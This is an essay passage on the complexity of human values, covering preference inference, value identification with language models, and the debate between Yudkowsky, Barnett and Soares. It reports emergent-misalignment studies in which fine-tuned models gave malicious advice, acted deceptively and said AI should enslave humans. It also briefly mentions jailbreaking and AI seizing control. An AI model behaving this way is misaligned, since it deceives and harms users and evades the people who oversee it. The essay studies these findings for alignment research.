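An AI helping Alice would tell her to fold the weak hand if it relied on the sensible explanation. With the greedy one, it would encourage her mistake, and with the reversed one, it would give her the wrong advice about both hands. Watching her for longer would not show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same actions.

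Simplicity does not help much either. Applying p to R produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is close to that minimum, since it consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. The reversed pair is about as complex as the original, so Kolmogorov complexity can't distinguish what Alice wants from its opposite. Taking running time into account, as Yudkowsky's thesis requires, makes no difference, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy.

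Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds.

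One argument against the conjecture is that if a brain works out what it wants and then how to get it, the shortest program for its behaviour might do the same. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the policy. But that would make it only as simple as the degenerate pairs, not simpler, and the reversed pair would still be just as simple.

The result depends on the reference machine. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and all the others are extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or wrapping up a policy add only a few bits. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But a person would already have to know which pair was sensible to design a language that encodes it as 0, just as the designer of the machine that prints Shakespeare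 from one bit must already have the play.

Their remedy is to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Information about how a decision was made can help too. One version of Alice might call because her cards make a win likely. Another might want to flatter her opponent by losing, and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. Examining their reasoning could distinguish the two even though they act identically, provided the examiner can tell what each part of the reasoning represents.

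*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) assumes that a person starts out making mistakes but improves in a particular way. It proves that some methods can then learn the person's preferences to a guaranteed standard, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even perfectly rational choices reveal only the differences between the values of the available actions, and recovering a unique reward function takes further restrictions.

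A learned goal that is nearly right may not be good enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as one reason human values are hard to specify. It then models an AI that rates a finite set of outcomes from 0 to 1. If people rate no outcome as perfect, a single wrong rating can be enough to make a very powerful AI bring about the worst outcome. For instance, an AI choosing among four settings of a railway junction might agree with people about three of them but give the highest rating to the one that causes a crash. The theorem shows that such errors are possible, but not how likely training is to produce them.

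K(values|people) may not be small if the data about people consists only of their behaviour, because the normative assumptions add to it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that simple assumptions will be enough, and they conjecture that the sensible pair is complex. Both can be true, because a kilobyte of assumptions would be very little work for a programmer but could make the sensible pair 2^8000 times less probable than a degenerate one under the universal prior.

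### Where the burden of proof falls

The count cannot determine how long the shortest description of human values is. A shortest description is always incompressible, give or take a few bits, because otherwise there would be a shorter one. This is true whether the description is a 20-byte principle or a 20-megabyte list. When Yudkowsky argues that a 1000-byte description of value probably has no shorter form, he assumes the figure of 1000 bytes, and the count provides no evidence for it.

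The count is more useful against a specific proposal for a simple goal, where it doesn't depend on a uniform draw. There are 2^160 strings of 20 bytes, and even if some of them specified a good goal for an AI, the vast majority would not. As with the 10,000 propositions, anyone who proposes one of these strings needs evidence that favours it over the others, and a general feeling that value ought to be simple is not enough.

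The evidence could come from the history of human values. Someone might show how evolution and culture turned a single goal into everything on Frankena's list, and then use that account to predict moral judgments that weren't used to devise it. If this worked, it would justify believing in a simple goal despite the count. If it didn't, that would be evidence against the particular proposal, but we still wouldn't know whether the shortest adequate description of human values takes a thousand bytes or a hundred million.

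## What language models changed, 2023 to 2026

Language models learn to predict text, and by 2023 the best could answer moral questions about as sensibly as most people. Nobody had written definitions of friendship or freedom into OpenAI's GPT-4, but it could use both ideas. In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should make people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's institute, somewhat more hopeful about AI.

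### Barnett's argument

Barnett's argument was about value identification, the problem of giving a machine a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad. An AI that merely understands human values does not solve this problem, because it might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a very capable AI to understand what people want, and had always thought it would be hard to make the AI care.

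GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to describe or show an outcome to a model, ask how good the outcome was, and use the answer as a value function. That function would exist even if a powerful AI was not motivated by it.

Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, to show that MIRI had expected this part to be hard as well. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom fills a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future models to fail dramatically at tasks like that. He also rejected the reply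 that a value function must be much better than an ordinary person's judgment. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay had described the target as all the judgments a person would make, and an ordinary brain already contains those.

One reader restated the argument as a thought experiment, and Barnett largely accepted the summary. If someone in 2000 had learned that a 100-line Python program could specify human values perfectly, they should have concluded that human values weren't very complex. By 2023, the reader suggested, a looser version existed, in which some of GPT-4's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) replaced the 100 lines and specified human values about as well as someone at the 85th percentile understands them.

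But a 100-line program that calls GPT-4 is short only if GPT-4's weights don't count towards its length, so the conclusion about complexity depends on whether they are counted. Barnett later said that simplicity wasn't his main point. He cared more that developers now had an explicit and cheap representation of human values, which they could use to give other AIs accurate feedback during training.

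### Predicting and preferring

Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into the AI's preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. Complexity mattered because a complicated goal is harder to put into an AI's preferences than a single bit. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might include them if anyone could build one, but they aren't what makes it so hard to build.

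In the preface he added to his 2007 essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky points out that its central example, the Outcome Pump, contains no AI. The Pump therefore has no understanding of its owner, which is why it blows up the building. The same essay says that a genie who shared all your standards would need only the instruction "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". So even in 2007, Yudkowsky accepted that a wish could be very short if the genie already shared the wisher's values. Barnett thought GPT-4 supplied much of the understanding the Pump lacked, while Yudkowsky thought the hard part was still making an AI act on those values.

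Barnett complained, fairly, that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky answered. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, addressed Barnett's actual claim more directly. He wrote that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good would also be very short, but nobody thinks it would solve much of the alignment problem. He argued that optimists needed to describe a specific way in which GPT-4 would help.

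Others answered that a stranger on the phone would know nothing about the decision, could not take in all the relevant information, and would be too slow to consult about every step. A language model could be part of the AI itself and work from the same information. These are good reasons to prefer the model to the stranger, but they don't show that its judgments would stay reliable if a powerful AI searched a vast number of possible outcomes for the one the model rated highest. If value is fragile, one bad mistake in the ratings could be enough to ruin the outcome, and a model that is as sensible as most people about everyday cases could still make that mistake.

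### Complex on a bare machine, simple for the model

Conditional complexity makes the dispute about the 100-line program easier to settle. Let V be human values, in the form of a program that judges any outcome, and let M be a language model. One way to produce V is to produce M first and then use it to get V. Up to small terms,

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V|M)

The first term can be very large while the second is small. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) experimented on a version of the language model Qwen with 14 billion parameters, or weights. At 16 bits each, these take up 224 billion bits, or 28 gigabytes.

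For the second term, consider the constitution that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, which describes the values and behaviour it wants them to have. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, gives its length as over 35,000 tokens. Anyone who has a language model can use its predictions to compress the text. At 3.7 bits per token, the average that Zhong and colleagues found for Reddit stories, the constitution would take about 130,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. That is less than a millionth of the size of the 14-billion-parameter model. (The constitution was written for a different model, so this only gives a sense of scale.)

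The instruction could be much shorter still. A hundred-character question about how good a thoughtful person would consider an outcome takes about a hundred bits, at Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character of English. Both the instruction and the question depend on the model having learned what the words mean. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

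Values can therefore need a long description on a bare machine but only a short one given a model trained on a great deal of human writing. GPT-4 neither refutes nor confirms Yudkowsky's thesis about hand-written goals. The upper bound of 224 billion bits is 36 times the limit that the genome sets for innate values, so we learn almost nothing from it about the size of K(V).

A short instruction also specifies only the model's approximation of V. To specify V itself, you would have to add corrections for the model's mistakes. Suppose the model gets 1% of a million yes-or-no moral questions wrong. If the mistakes follow no pattern, it takes about 81,000 bits to specify which 10,000 answers to change. If they do follow a pattern, a short correction might be enough, but someone would have to discover the pattern first.

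Soares had conceded much of this in a 2023 comment. He agreed that the phrase "algorithmic complexity" was misleading, because what matters is whether value is simple in terms of the AI's own concepts. Value might be complex on an ordinary reference machine but simple given everything the AI has seen, and then its complexity might not be much of an obstacle. He also agreed that Arbital's page on the complexity of value doesn't make a convincing case that this complexity matters for alignment in practice.

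But Soares didn't particularly expect things to turn out that way, and he thought language models were little evidence that the concepts they learn are compact or correct. His argument relied more on fragility, because many concepts are close to the right one. Someone replied that a model could hardly understand human writing so well without human concepts. This reply is persuasive for ordinary uses of a word like "good", but less so for the strange cases a very powerful AI might bring about, which people have written little about and may not agree on.

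Another participant pointed out that even if the model's concept of good were perfect, a better model would make *every* goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. Somebody else in the discussion remarked that the short program might end up asking GPT what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks is good. If it takes 110 bits to point to "what is good for people" and 100 bits to point to "what people will approve of", a learner that used the universal prior would favour approval by 1,024 to 1 until it met a case where the two goals conflicted. Real training doesn't follow that prior exactly, but the difference in length between the right goal and its rivals matters more than the length of either.

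### Which values models infer from choices

When two explanations fit the same choices, researchers can test which one a model's predictions follow. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed models a series of choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always choose a formal assistant that avoided harm over an informal one that was fair. The benchmark then swapped the styles, and the model had to predict whether the same user would choose an informal assistant that avoided harm or a formal one that was fair. Predicting the informal assistant treats the moral value, rather than the style, as the reason for the earlier choices.

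A model that always followed the moral value would score 1, and one that guessed would average 0.5. The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. Seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models reason step by step first, the average fell to 0.25. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33.

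The score of 0.30 does not mean the models were wrong 70% of the time, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly and some people do choose assistants for their style. Human participants picked the option that matched the user's value in 91% of trials, but the researchers had told them what that value was, so there is no human score for the task the models faced. The result of 0.33 is harder to excuse, because by then the models had been told what to look for. They did well when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options expressed, so the difficulty seems to be working out the value from the choices.

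The nine models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the experiment illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. It also suggests that K(V|M) depends on how people point the model to the values. A model may interpret the word "harm" correctly and still fail to infer that a series of choices was about harm.

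### Emergent misalignment and the missing core

Yudkowsky had argued that normativity has no simple core, so an AI that learns to act well on some problems may act badly on others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues studied something close to the reverse, in which models learned to act badly on one task. They trained GPT-4o and other models to write code with security holes without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans, though they sometimes still behaved well. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It didn't occur when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

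Soligo and colleagues got the same effect with bad medical advice and with reckless advice about extreme sports. The 14-billion-parameter model represents each token with 5,120 numbers at a given stage of processing. The researchers took the difference between these numbers for misaligned and aligned answers. Adding that difference to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model largely restored good behaviour. The differences from models trained on different kinds of bad advice had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions would score near 0.

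At 16 bits each, the 5,120 numbers take up about 82,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. That is enough to describe how to make the model broadly misaligned, given the model itself.

Making a model misaligned in only one area turned out to be harder than making it generally misaligned. An update on this work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. To confine the misalignment to medicine, the researchers had to penalise the model for changing its answers on other subjects. It then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the model became generally misaligned again. The generally misaligned version fitted the medical examples better and needed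 a smaller change to the model.

This is some evidence against the idea that good behaviour consists of many independent parts, at least as language models represent it. If the parts were independent, training on bad code shouldn't have changed a model's answers about human slavery. Yudkowsky said in February 2025 that he wouldn't have predicted the result (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). He called it "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far", because it suggested that good things were getting tangled up together in "a central preference vector". If so, developers might get more useful work out of AIs before any turned on people. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought it was bad news, because the models had generalised wrongly in a counterintuitive way.

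Yudkowsky did not think the result would last. He attributed it to language models being poorly organised internally, and expected a superintelligence to separate its preferences from its other abilities. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares later called it a minor positive update. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they doubt that the direction inside the model represents real goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They add that a model can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it.

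The experiments don't show that normativity has a simple core in Yudkowsky's sense, because a change can have a short description even when the thing it changes is complex. Turning off the power stops every appliance in a house, even though the appliances don't share a simple design. The 10-kilobyte change works only because the model's other 28 gigabytes already contain a great deal about how good and bad people talk.

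There may not be one shared cause. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues) proposes that models store many features in overlapping form, so training that strengthens one also strengthens nearby harmful ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The researchers could partly predict which questions would draw the most misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the harmful training. The pattern therefore seems to depend on associations the model already had, which could come from how people write about villains as easily as from any simple principle of ethics.

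### Whether models have taken on human values

By 2025 some people thought the larger problem, value loading, was nearly solved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described it in 2014 as the problem of how to get an AI to adopt a value as its own final goal. JD Pressman, a writer on AI, said in 2025 that it had "basically been solved", meaning that people could now get a general AI to internalise human values and act on them before it became superintelligent.

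A critic answered that people can still jailbreak every language model, using a suitable prompt to make it abandon its values. If some text can put a model into an unaligned state, the critic argued, the model has not internalised the values. Pressman conceded that "solved" was probably an overstatement and that "generalise" would have been a better word than "internalise". But he maintained that a description of human values is useful even if nothing has internalised those values. He could describe the values of people he disagreed with, and a language model could likewise describe what people want for a planning system to use.

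Pressman is right that this is far more than anyone had in 2014, but it answers the value identification problem, not the one Bostrom posed. Jailbreaking also shows the disadvantage of a small K(V|M). A model that acts on human values because of a few sentences may stop when given a few others.

A more cautious version of the optimistic view appeared in 2026, holding that language models had made alignment tractable but had not solved it. Developers can now say what they want in English, and models often grasp the spirit of a request. If a child asks where to find the farm the family dog went to live on, for example, a model can work out that it should tell the child to ask their parents. But a model without lasting memory has to keep to its values only until the conversation ends, which is the easiest version of the problem.

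In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith gives a reason to think that a model's understanding of human values could help shape its motives. Natural selection could not have made early humans care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no such concept. Language models, however, learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape what the models want, though he still finds it quite plausible that their motives will turn out to be strange.

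He also thinks safety may not require getting human values exactly right. He accepts that value is fragile if an AI pursues long-term goals with great power, but he would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize control. Such an AI could have odd motives and still be safe, because it would only have to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually met. Similarly, a program that recognises cats can be reliable enough without agreeing with people about every picture.

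That still requires an AI to act on what it understands, and current models do not always do what their developers intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives examples of such actions by Claude.
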